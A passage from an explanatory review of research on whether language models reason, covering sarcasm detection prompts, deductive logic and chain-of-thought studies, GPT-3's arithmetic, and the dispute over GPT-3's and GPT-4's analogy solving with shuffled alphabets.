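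This is the opposite of what Strachan and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5, which took ironic remarks literally. The models differ, but the wording of the prompts probably matters too. "Did the speaker believe it?" doesn't mention sarcasm, while Zhang and colleagues' prompt mentions "a sarcasm classification task" at the start. Prompts had a similar effect on whether models reported puns.

### Is detecting sarcasm step-by-step reasoning?

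All of this assumes that understanding sarcasm involves reasoning, which Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) doubt in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* They argue that people take in a remark's wording, context and emotion together, in no fixed order, and simply see that it is sarcastic. If so, a model may be good at detecting sarcasm without being good at reasoning.

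They tested this by comparing prompts. A "chain of contradiction" prompt asks the model to identify the surface sentiment of a text, then the true intention, and finally whether the two match. "Graph of cues" lets the model choose which clue to examine next until it is confident. "Bagging of cues" has the model make several separate judgements from random sets of clues, in no set order, and takes the majority answer. "Tensor of cues" combines the model's internal representations of three types of clue.

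The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over four collections. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for sarcastic texts and the F1 for the rest, so a model that labels everything sarcastic scores poorly.

| Prompt | Step by step? | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | No | 67.8 | 73.3 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| General chain of thought | Yes | 55.7 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 42.1 |
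| Chain of contradiction | Yes | 70.7 | 74.7 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| Graph of cues | Yes | 67.0 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Bagging of cues | No | 66.8 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.9 |
| Tensor of cues | No | Not run | Not run | 65.2 | 68.4 |

Yao and colleagues concede that the comparison gives no clear answer, but they think the two small models support their view. Most of that support comes from the tensor method, which was the only one trained on labelled examples, so its success may show only that training helps. The best prompt for the two stronger models was a step-by-step one.

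One *SarcasmBench* result seems to favour Yao and colleagues. GPT-4's average F1 fell from 68.4 to 64.7 when it was prompted to write out its reasoning. On the collection labelled by authors, it found almost the same number of sarcastic posts, 33, but its false alarms rose from 58 to 97. This may be because a model told to analyse a remark for sarcasm can nearly always find a hidden attitude. GPT-5.1's false alarms fell when it had to explain puns, perhaps because a pun needs two particular words and a missing one is easier to notice.

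These experiments also can't show how the models do it. A prompt controls what a model writes, but a model that answers in one word may still have gone through intermediate stages in its layers. When a model does write out its steps, they may have had little to do with its answer.

The papers' theoretical argument is weaker. Both give an example meant to show that sarcasm doesn't follow logic: Alice has fallen for Bob, and Bob is head over heels for Claire, but it doesn't follow that Alice likes Claire. This has nothing to do with sarcasm, because even in sincere sentences, liking someone doesn't imply liking the people they like.

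The speed with which people understand sarcasm doesn't settle whether they reason about it. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people process sarcasm in several brain networks in parallel, but parallel processing is compatible with drawing a conclusion from evidence. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on humour, sarcasm and similar skills, treats understanding sarcasm as drawing a conclusion from clues and background knowledge, often through several inferences.

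Whether understanding sarcasm takes reasoning probably depends on the remark. "Oh great, another Monday" is such a common complaint that people and models can recognise it without working anything out. The father's remark in the car takes more working out, at least for someone who hasn't met a similar story. A model that interpreted many such remarks correctly, in new situations and with sincere versions mixed in, would meet a broad definition of reasoning, but not Nwadike and colleagues' stricter definition of reasoning as a search. A high score on tweets is weak evidence of reasoning under either definition, because so many sarcastic tweets follow familiar patterns.

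### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't confirmed that step-by-step prompts help. Inoshita and Mizuno tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on three collections. It was right 73.1% of the time when it answered directly, 72.2% with bagging and 71.8% with the chain of contradiction, which had given GPT-4o a small advantage.

Their own system reached 75.0%. It uses separate prompts to rate the literal meaning, imagine a likely situation, estimate how people would feel about it and judge the speaker's intention. A simple statistical formula then combines the ratings. Removing the intention rating lowered the score substantially, and by more than removing the size of the clash did. This fits the idea that a clash alone doesn't make a remark sarcastic. However, the researchers had fitted the formula to labelled examples, and we can learn little from the system's design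 about what GPT-4.1-mini does when it answers directly. The system also has to invent the situation, because it receives only the text.

Zhou and colleagues got a larger improvement by dividing the work among several copies of GPT-4o with different instructions and showing them similar labelled posts. The average macro-F1 was 77.7, or about 75 without the labelled posts, compared with 67.8 for GPT-4o answering directly. But the scores for direct answers match Yao and colleagues' to two decimal places, so Zhou and colleagues seem to have copied them. If so, part of the improvement could come from a different version of GPT-4o or different settings.

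All these scores are well below 100%, but they don't show that models understand sarcasm worse than people do. With labels this noisy, a score in the seventies might be close to what a careful reader would get from the same text. The models tested are also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

Written posts leave out much of what people use to recognise sarcasm, such as a flat voice or rolling eyes. *SarcasmReasoner* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on video clips, including 1,202 lines from an English-language collection, half of them sarcastic. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model that can process sound and video, scored a macro-F1 of about 55 on the English clips, hardly better than guessing. Further training raised its score to 72.

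Li and colleagues also warn that a model can give the right label but justify it with evidence that isn't in the clip, such as a mocking tone or an eye roll. They therefore trained a second model to check explanations for invented evidence, and rewarded the first model for explanations that passed. People who compared explanations from before and after this change tended to prefer the new ones for their use of visual evidence.

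## Testing deductive logic

Scores on sarcasm tests depend on labels that people dispute. Deductive logic avoids this problem because its answers can be proved. An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) defines deduction as the process of making and justifying valid arguments.

Validity depends on an argument's form. If every cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore, and the inference is still valid if invented words replace "cat" and "carnivore". Testers can therefore write thousands of new questions with known answers. They can't do this with jokes, because changing a word usually ruins them. A model may still have learned a common form of argument as a template, but it can't rely on whether the conclusion is true to answer these questions.

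### Green cheese

A valid argument can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false:

- The moon is made of green cheese.
- Cows chew cud.
- Therefore, the moon is made of green cheese.

This has the form "A and B, therefore A". It could fail only if A were both true and false, so it is valid whatever A and B are.

A GPT-3 user wrote an argument that the moon is made of green cheese as a single "if" sentence and asked the model whether the sentence was true. GPT-3 answered that it wasn't. When the prompt described GPT-3 as an expert in logic, it answered that the implication was false because the moon is not made of green cheese, which addressed the truth of the conclusion instead of whether it followed from the premises.

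Another user tried a dialogue between a student and a professor of logic. The professor, as written by GPT-3, agreed that "A and B" implies A, and that if grass is blue and 2 + 2 is 4, then grass is blue. But the professor rejected the inference about green cheese, and even denied that if the moon is made of green cheese, then it is made of green cheese.

The false conclusion can't be the whole explanation, because grass isn't blue either. The claim that the moon is made of green cheese is a stock example of a falsehood, so a denial probably appeared near most mentions of it in GPT-3's training text. The professor also accepted the same inference about "blurbles" that can "fnurble", but rejected it when it was the first question in the dialogue. GPT-3 seems to have relied more on the earlier answers than on a rule it already had.

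The user then asked for a step-by-step explanation of the green cheese inference and published six of the replies. Five began by agreeing that the inference was correct, but the user counted only three as right. One of the other two went on to deny the inference, and the other gave a muddled reason. A test that recorded only yes or no would have given GPT-3 five out of six. (Both users called the model simply "GPT-3", so it may have been an instruction-tuned version.)

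Most collections of reasoning problems have yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers because these are easy to grade, but a system can easily get such answers right for the wrong reason. Arkoudas therefore argues that nobody can properly assess a system's reasoning without asking it to explain its answers.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

Arithmetic has the same advantage as logic, since the answer follows from the numbers and a tester can pick new numbers at random. Brown and colleagues gave the original GPT-3 2,000 random problems of each of ten kinds and counted only exact answers. With solved examples in the prompt, it scored:

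| Length of numbers | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Three digits | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Four digits | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| Five digits | 9–10% | 9–10% |

As with the three-digit subtractions, hardly any of the three-digit additions were in the training text, where Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000. They also found that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was trying to do the calculation. That is plausible, though a model that predicted each digit from similar sums might make the same mistake.

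GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right. If it had added column by column, with a constant chance of error per column, it would have got about 75% of four-digit additions and 69% of five-digit additions right. Its real scores were far lower, perhaps partly because tokenization split many long numbers into fragments of uneven length.

GPT-3 also solved only 21.3% of problems such as 9 × (7 + 5), even though they contain only one-digit numbers. It could add two-digit numbers perfectly, so the addition was probably not the difficulty. But it had to give the final answer without first writing down the 12.

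GPT-3's results on sentences were weaker evidence about logic. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, it scored 69% with 32 examples in the prompt, where guessing would give about 50%. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and several rewordings of the prompt didn't help. Brown and colleagues suspected that it had trouble comparing two pieces of text in general. If so, its low score on RTE may have had little to do with inference.

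### When logic and belief conflict

People make mistakes like GPT-3's about the moon. Psychologists have found that people reason more accurately when the logical answer agrees with what they already believe, which they call a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example:

- All students read.
- Some people who read are professors.
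- Therefore, some students are professors.

The argument is invalid, because the professors who read might not be students. Most people see this. But if "are professors" becomes "write essays", many accept the argument, although its form hasn't changed. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

A revised version of the paper compares nearly a thousand people with five language models, including GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The researchers wrote new problems of three kinds, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

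In the easiest problems, people and models completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", where the logical ending is "seas are smaller than puddles". Both were usually right, and the researchers found no significant effect of believability on accuracy. But the models were less confident when the logical ending was unbelievable, as measured by the gap between the probabilities they gave the logical and illogical endings.

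The second kind were arguments like the one about students. People and all five models did better when believable conclusions were valid and unbelievable ones were invalid. Their main mistake was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable.

The hardest test was a version of the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could prove the rule false. The right cards are D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could. Most people choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show what four people are drinking or how old they are.

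The models were generally more accurate than the people, who as a group did no better than chance. Realistic rules helped the models too, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five. The slowest 15% of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance only when the rule was realistic.

If a content effect proves that a system can't reason, then most people can't reason either. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, in both people and models. They offer two possible reasons why models and people make similar mistakes. The models may have copied people's mistakes from the training text, or relying on beliefs may be a good strategy for any person or model that mostly encounters believable sentences. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and people and models could make similar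 mistakes through different processes.

The results for nonsense words are stronger evidence against GPT-3.5. When an argument was about invented things, GPT-3.5 tended to call it valid whether it was or not. The versions of Google's PaLM 2 were fairly good at telling valid nonsense arguments from invalid ones. So some language models of that time could judge an argument by its form when they couldn't rely on its content, but GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't, at least when it had to answer without working through the argument first.

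### Proofs about wumpuses

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) checked the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Their program, PrOntoQA, generates logic puzzles. It makes up a chain of categories linked by statements such as "every wumpus is an impus", gives some of them properties, and puts an individual into one category. The model must write out a proof and then say whether a statement about that individual is true or false. The only rule of inference it needs is that if all Fs are Gs and x is an F, then x is a G. Each puzzle requires using this rule one, three or five times.

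The program generates its sentences from a simple grammar, so another program can translate the model's proof back into logic and check every line. The categories can be invented or real, and the real ones can appear in true statements or in false ones such as "all mammals are cats".

Saparov and He had to remove an obvious shortcut from their puzzles. Suppose the question is whether Alex is hot, and the only sentence about heat is "Every dumpus is not hot". A model can answer "false" without working out whether Alex is a dumpus. In puzzles like this, text-davinci-002 got nearly all the answers right, so Saparov and He added a sentence about an unrelated category, such as "Every yumpus is hot", so that the model would have to work out which sentence applied.

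In one puzzle, Alex is a zumpus, and the proof that Alex is not hot takes five steps. With eight solved puzzles in its prompt, text-davinci-002 wrote this proof:

| Step | Conclusion about Alex | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tumpus | Yes |
| 2 | A wumpus | Yes |
| 3 | An impus | Yes |
| 4 | A dumpus | Yes |
| 5 | A vumpus | Yes, but the proof needed "not hot" here |
| 6 | A numpus | Yes, but it doesn't help |
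| 7 | A jompus | No, the puzzle doesn't say that numpuses are jompuses |
| 8 | A rompus | Yes, if step 7 is accepted |
| 9 | A zumpus | Yes, but this is where the proof started |
| 10 | Feisty | Yes, but it doesn't help |

It then answered "True", meaning that Alex is hot.

At step 5, the puzzle allowed two conclusions about dumpuses, and the model drew the one that led away from the answer. In the five-step puzzles with invented categories, about 93% of the model's steps followed directly from the rules and about 6% were invalid. But when a proof failed, the first mistake was usually like this one, a valid step that didn't help reach the answer. The longer the model stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return.

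The model completed fewer proofs when the puzzle listed its rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed. With the rules in reverse order and invented categories, it completed 54.5% of the five-step proofs. Saparov and He describe this as chance, which seems too harsh, because a coin toss gives the right true-or-false answer half the time but doesn't produce a chain of valid steps leading to it.

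The puzzles were much easier when they used real categories with true relations between them, and the model did as well with five steps as with three. It could skip steps by using facts it had learned in training, such as that cats are mammals. When the relations between real categories were scrambled, it did slightly worse than with invented categories. These differences are also a content effect, but the model could still prove things about invented categories such as wumpuses, which it can't have learned from its training text.

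Saparov and He tried two ways of improving the model's choices. They sampled 40 proofs for each puzzle and took the one with the most support, which raised the success rate only from 54.5% to 56%. When they showed the model examples of going down a wrong path and backing up, it scored 55%. Each test used only 100 puzzles and could have missed a modest improvement. But in the failures they inspected, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so more sampling was unlikely to help.

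Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning strictly, as a search. By that definition, choosing the next step matters most, and text-davinci-002 was poor at it. By a looser definition, its valid steps about unfamiliar things are enough to count as reasoning.

Neither conclusion applies to the GPT-3 of 2020. Saparov and He also tested that model, davinci, but only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. The smaller models made more invalid steps, so they had trouble even before they had to choose a direction.

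### Chain of thought

The PrOntoQA prompts used chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) popularised the technique with maths word problems. In one, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model answered 27 after a standard prompt, which gave only the final answers to its example problems. When the examples also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer.

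On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, eight examples with working (chain-of-thought prompting) raised a model's score from 15.6% to 46.9%. Wei and colleagues call this model "GPT-3 175B", but it was the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. On problems that needed only one operation, the model's score fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%. Small models usually did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

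Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked for the final answer. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 went from 10.4% to 40.7%. They also tested the 2020 model, using MultiArith, an easier collection of multi-step problems:

| Prompt | davinci (2020) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
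|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

With the phrase alone, davinci did much worse than text-davinci-001, but with worked examples it did slightly better. This fits their training, because the phrase is an instruction, which text-davinci-001 was trained to follow, while worked examples give a base model like davinci a pattern to continue.

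Writing out the steps also introduces errors. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the Ferris wheel, and the task is to work out what the ride cost. When prompted with the phrase, the model correctly calculated that the 9 tickets he used cost 81 dollars, which was the answer. It then subtracted 81 from the 117 dollars Adam had spent on all 13 tickets, and answered 36.

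### Does the prompt reveal an ability or supply one?

If a better prompt raises a model's score from 18% to 79%, the model may have had the ability all along, or the prompt may have supplied part of it. A prompt can help by showing what form of answer is wanted, teaching a method, or letting the model write things down.

Some of the gains that Kojima and colleagues report come from the form of the model's answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, text-davinci-002 rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the phrase. Guessing would get about half right, so a score of 12.7% suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer. When the researchers ended the prompt with "The answer is", the gain disappeared. The model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. On MultiArith, the same change to the ending made little difference.

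The phrase "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so it can't have taught the model any. Other wordings that encouraged step-by-step work also helped. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 solved 74.5% of the problems with "Let's think about this logically", but 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", close to the 17.7% it solved with no phrase at all. The phrase therefore seems to have revealed an ability to solve these problems that text-davinci-002 already had.

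Worked examples contain much more information, so they might teach a method as well. Wei and colleagues tested whether a method would carry over to longer problems by asking PaLM, Google's predecessor to PaLM 2, to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The examples all used two-word names. With written steps, the largest PaLM got about 95% of three-word names and 63% of four-word names right, and it failed without them. The longer names required more than copying the examples, although the examples did show exactly what to repeat.

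The MultiArith scores partly support Gwern Branwen's view that bad prompts were hiding the abilities of davinci, the GPT-3 of 2020. It scored 8.1% when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, and 44.3% when they also showed the working. So some of its failures on multi-step problems were due to prompts that demanded an immediate answer. But even with worked examples, davinci got more than half of these fairly easy problems wrong and did no better than chance on PrOntoQA. MultiArith dates from 2015, so davinci may also have seen some of its problems and solutions in training, which can't have happened with PrOntoQA's randomly generated problems.

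Chain of thought also lets a model write down a result and use it later, because each step becomes part of the text that the model reads when it produces the next one. A model that answers at once can't do this. Someone who can multiply 47 by 86 on paper but not in their head can still multiply. The gains from chain of thought show a similar ability, one that depends on writing out the steps.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone explained the improvement. They had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots instead of steps before its answer. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote real steps first. Writing the steps after the answer gave 6.1%. So the content of the steps mattered, and they had to come before the answer. This doesn't establish that the steps describe how the model reached its answer, and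 Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

### Deduction in newer models

In 2023, Arkoudas tested GPT-4 on 21 problems, most of them written for the test, and reported that it solved none. Arkoudas considered its written explanations worse than its wrong answers because they showed confusion about basic ideas, such as when one statement follows from another. Arkoudas concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite flashes of brilliance.

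Arkoudas writes that if a person made mistakes like GPT-4's and also produced many examples of perfect reasoning, the likely explanation would be memorisation or cheating. The failures are good evidence that GPT-4 was unreliable, but this conclusion goes too far, because under that rule no success could count in GPT-4's favour. The opposite mistake is to excuse GPT-3's failures by saying it was only acting like a dumb human.

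Arkoudas also points out that no algorithm, and therefore no language model, can solve every problem in logic, but acknowledges that people can't either. Only testing can show whether a particular system can reason as well as a trained engineer.

The best models of 2026 can solve much harder problems than these tests contain. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software has verified some of the proofs line by line. PrOntoQA applied the same kind of check to text-davinci-002, on much easier material. Saparov and He noted that a mathematical proof offers many more possible steps at each point than their puzzles do, so finding one depends even more on choosing the right steps. The weakness they found in 2022 was therefore not a permanent limit on language models.

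Proofs like these are weaker evidence about content effects, because the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested had to judge each argument immediately, while a model searching for a proof can write at length and go back over its work. A newer model could be excellent at proofs and still accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion when it has to answer in one word.

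## The dispute over GPT-3 and analogies

Solving an analogy means finding a relation in one case and applying it to another. Psychologists use analogies to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar things. In December 2022, three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported that GPT-3 did as well as students, or better, on most of the analogies they gave it. Other researchers altered the problems and got much worse results. The dispute is unusually well documented because both sides published their problems and also tested them on people.

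### SAT analogies

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had already tested the original GPT-3 in 2020 on 374 multiple-choice analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam that included analogies until 2005. In one question, the correct match for the pair "audacious" and "boldness" was "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy". GPT-3 got 53.7% right with no worked examples in the prompt, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with several. College applicants had averaged 57%, and guessing would get 20%.

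Beating the average applicant is less impressive than it sounds because these questions are partly a vocabulary test, and GPT-3 had trained on far more text than any applicant had read. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021), a study of analogies in language models, reports that GPT-3, when given no examples, did no better than LRA, a 2005 method that compares pairs of words by the phrases that link them in a large collection of text. A fairly simple program could therefore match that score using word statistics alone.

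### The UCLA tests

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wanted problems that GPT-3 couldn't have seen. They invented the digit matrices, a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test made of shapes. In this one, the task is to fill in the last cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
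| Middle row | 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| Bottom row | 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

Each position in a cell follows its own rule. The first digits in every row are 5, 8 and 1 in some order, so the missing one is 8. The second digit stays the same along a row, which gives 2. The third digits in every row are 3, 2 and 7 in some order, which leaves 3. The answer is 8 2 3.

The model they call GPT-3 was the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003. They also tested earlier versions, including the 2020 base model, and report that these did well in some settings.

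On the digit matrices, GPT-3 beat the average of 40 UCLA students. Webb and colleagues compared the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When both had to write the answer, GPT-3's odds were 1.88 times the students'. For a student who gets 50% of the problems right, odds that much higher would mean getting 65% right. When both chose from eight answers, the ratio was 6.27. But the students varied widely, and the best one got every problem right.

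The second test used letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students here too, with an odds ratio of 1.76. It did worse when the researchers left out the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern:", though its scores stayed within the students' range.

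The third test used four sets of word analogies, including the SAT questions. GPT-3 matched or beat people on three sets and scored slightly below them on the fourth.

On both new problem sets, GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem. Webb and colleagues suggest that training on so much text may have forced GPT-3 to develop mechanisms like those behind human analogies. They also say it may work in a completely different way, and they call its abilities "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence" because it learned them from text that people wrote.

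### Stories and gumballs

Students clearly did better than GPT-3 at comparing stories. The task was to pick which of two stories had the same pattern of causes and effects as a third. The significance levels that Webb and colleagues report correspond to 27 right answers out of 36 for GPT-3 when the stories were about similar characters and things, and 24 out of 36 when they weren't. The second score is not clearly better than guessing. Of the 54 students, 15 made no mistakes.

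The researchers also tested whether one story could help GPT-3 solve a problem in another. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Given only this problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When the problem followed a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress along several roads, GPT-3 gave the intended solution and correctly matched the general with the doctor and the army with the rays.

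This is a famous psychology experiment, so the two stories may have appeared together in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 failed to solve the tumour problem without the general's story, which shows that the problem alone wasn't enough to make it repeat a memorised answer, but adding the story may have been.

GPT-3 did worse on a problem from a study of children. The task is to move gumballs from one bowl to another that is out of reach, using things such as a walking cane, a sheet of posterboard and a cardboard tube. Children are more likely to find a solution after hearing a story about a genie who moves jewels between two bottles. GPT-3 mostly produced elaborate plans that made no mechanical sense. When asked, it could match parts of the story to parts of the problem, but it still couldn't use those matches to find a solution.

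Webb and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-3's poor grasp of physical objects, and note that the children had real objects in front of them. This is plausible, since GPT-3 got the comparison right. But people use analogies mainly to solve problems, so listing the matching parts is only part of the skill.

### One problem in two alphabets

Hodel and West, two researchers at the University of Washington, doubted that the letter strings were new to GPT-3. In *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023), they point out that such problems appear on a number of web pages, as Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review. They therefore put the alphabet in a random order:

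xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

GPT-3 received this alphabet, with spaces between the letters, at the start of each prompt. Here is a problem in both alphabets, first with a step of one letter and then with a step of two:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example, one step | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Problem | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |
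| Example, two steps | a b c d → a b c f | x y l k → x y l b |
| Problem | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
| Answer | i j k n | t n j a |

In the ordinary alphabet, a model can get i j k m without understanding the example, because m comes soon after i, j and k in many of the texts it was trained on. In the shuffled alphabet, following the usual order gives the wrong answer, because s usually follows r. The model has to identify that k changed to the next letter in the new order, then make the same change to r.

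A model can still solve a one-step problem by copying. If it is asked to extend "t n j r" by one letter, it can copy the "q" from the sequence "t n j r q" in the prompt. Hodel and West added the two-step problems to rule this out.

They tested text-davinci-003, the model Webb and colleagues had used, on 50 problems of each of six types. With the shuffled alphabet and the larger step, the model got fewer than 10% right on four types: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter back, and replacing a letter that doesn't belong. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters, which don't require a letter that isn't already in the string. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals.

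Hodel and West conclude that GPT-3 relied on its training text. The results support this for letter strings but provide little evidence about the digit matrices, which were new. They also argue that comparing a model with people can't settle whether it reasons. Adults would probably do better than children on these problems, but nobody would conclude from that that children can't reason.

### Lewis and Mitchell's comparison

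In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically. Their "counterfactual tasks" are altered problems, a method they took from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, making seven alphabets for each number, and made two more alphabets out of symbols. They gave the problems to text-davinci-003, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and more than 130 people recruited online.

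Across all the alphabets, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well however many letters had moved, while the models got worse as more letters moved and did worst with symbols. In this study, the models generally did worse than people even with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 didn't score much lower than it had for Webb and colleagues, but Lewis and Mitchell's paid participants did better than the UCLA students, who took part for course credit. Whether GPT-3 beats people at simple letter strings therefore depends on which people take the test.

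People and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. A letter-string problem has no single correct answer, and the researchers counted the one that seemed most natural as correct. Someone who sees a b c d change to a b c e could conclude that the last letter always becomes e, and answer i j k e. About 39% of people's wrong answers followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

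Lewis and Mitchell extended the study in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They added problems in which the second string also differs in form from the first, for example by running backwards or doubling every letter:

| Extra differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 22% |
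| Three | 26% | 16% | 20% |

People also did poorly on the harder problems. GPT-3 scored nearly as well as they did on problems with one extra difference, but only because its score excludes the versions with symbol alphabets, which people found especially hard.

The same study repeated the digit matrices with GPT-4, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by then. GPT-4 got 81% right and people 72%, much as Webb and colleagues would have expected. Replacing the digits with symbols made hardly any difference to either score, but moving the blank from the last cell to a random one lowered GPT-4's score to 48%, while people scored 77%. GPT-4 had no trouble saying where the blank was, so it probably understood the task. It could evidently find the rules without familiar digits, but it could apply them reliably only in the usual layout.

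In the story test, GPT-4 did better than people overall, scoring 31 out of 36 (86%) compared with their 78%. But it got all 18 right when the correct story came first and only 13 when it came second, while the order made no difference to people. When the correct story was reworded so that its sentences no longer resembled the original's, GPT-4's score fell to 26 out of 36 (72%) and people's to 70%. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to show whether rewording affects GPT-4 more than people.

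### Is the difficulty only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that problems with a shuffled alphabet also test the ability to count positions in a list, and that language models were known to be bad at this. If so, a model could be good at analogies and still fail these problems.

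To test this, they used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the model has to change k w b f in the same way. Without being told to use code or letter positions, GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, counting from zero. It found that the last letter had gone from position 15 to 17, so it moved f from 6 to 8 and gave the right answer, k w b t.

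The journal version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), reports that GPT-4 got 21.7% right without code, but did about as well as people with code. When the researchers told the version that could use code not to, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped, but not enough to match people. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, and it was right 10.8% of the time.

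GPT-4's accuracy varied by type of problem. Judging by the errors listed in the 2024 version, it got 70 of 120 problems right with code. It got 64 of 80 right across four of the six types, but only 6 of 20 sorting problems. It got none of the 20 problems in which it had to replace a letter that didn't belong, although 16 of those answers followed some other valid rule.

The 2024 version also considers whether Hodel and West's problems were in GPT-4's training data, since they were online before that data ended. GPT-4 did almost as well with a new shuffled alphabet, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

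Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that these problems require counting. To find the letter after r, one only has to find r in the list and read the next letter. In their tests, GPT-4 did this almost perfectly, and GPT-3 was right 82% of the time when the letters were rearranged. They also object to turning letters into numbers, because Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string problems so that arithmetic would play no role.

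Both sides have evidence for their view, because GPT-4 could name the next letter but couldn't say how far apart two letters were. A solver needs both skills to see how the letter changed in the example and then make the same change in the problem. Webb and colleagues treat the first step as preparation for the analogy, which seems wrong because finding the relation in the example is a large part of solving an analogy. In their favor, GPT-4 worked out for itself that it should compare positions, and it used code only to look them up.

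Webb and colleagues concede that people don't solve these problems by writing code. They answer the complaint about numbers by arguing that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. They limit their conclusion to analogies and accept that models may rely on something close to retrieval in other kinds of reasoning, such as logic. Lewis and Mitchell grant that the models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning, and say they didn't test prompts that ask for step-by-step work.
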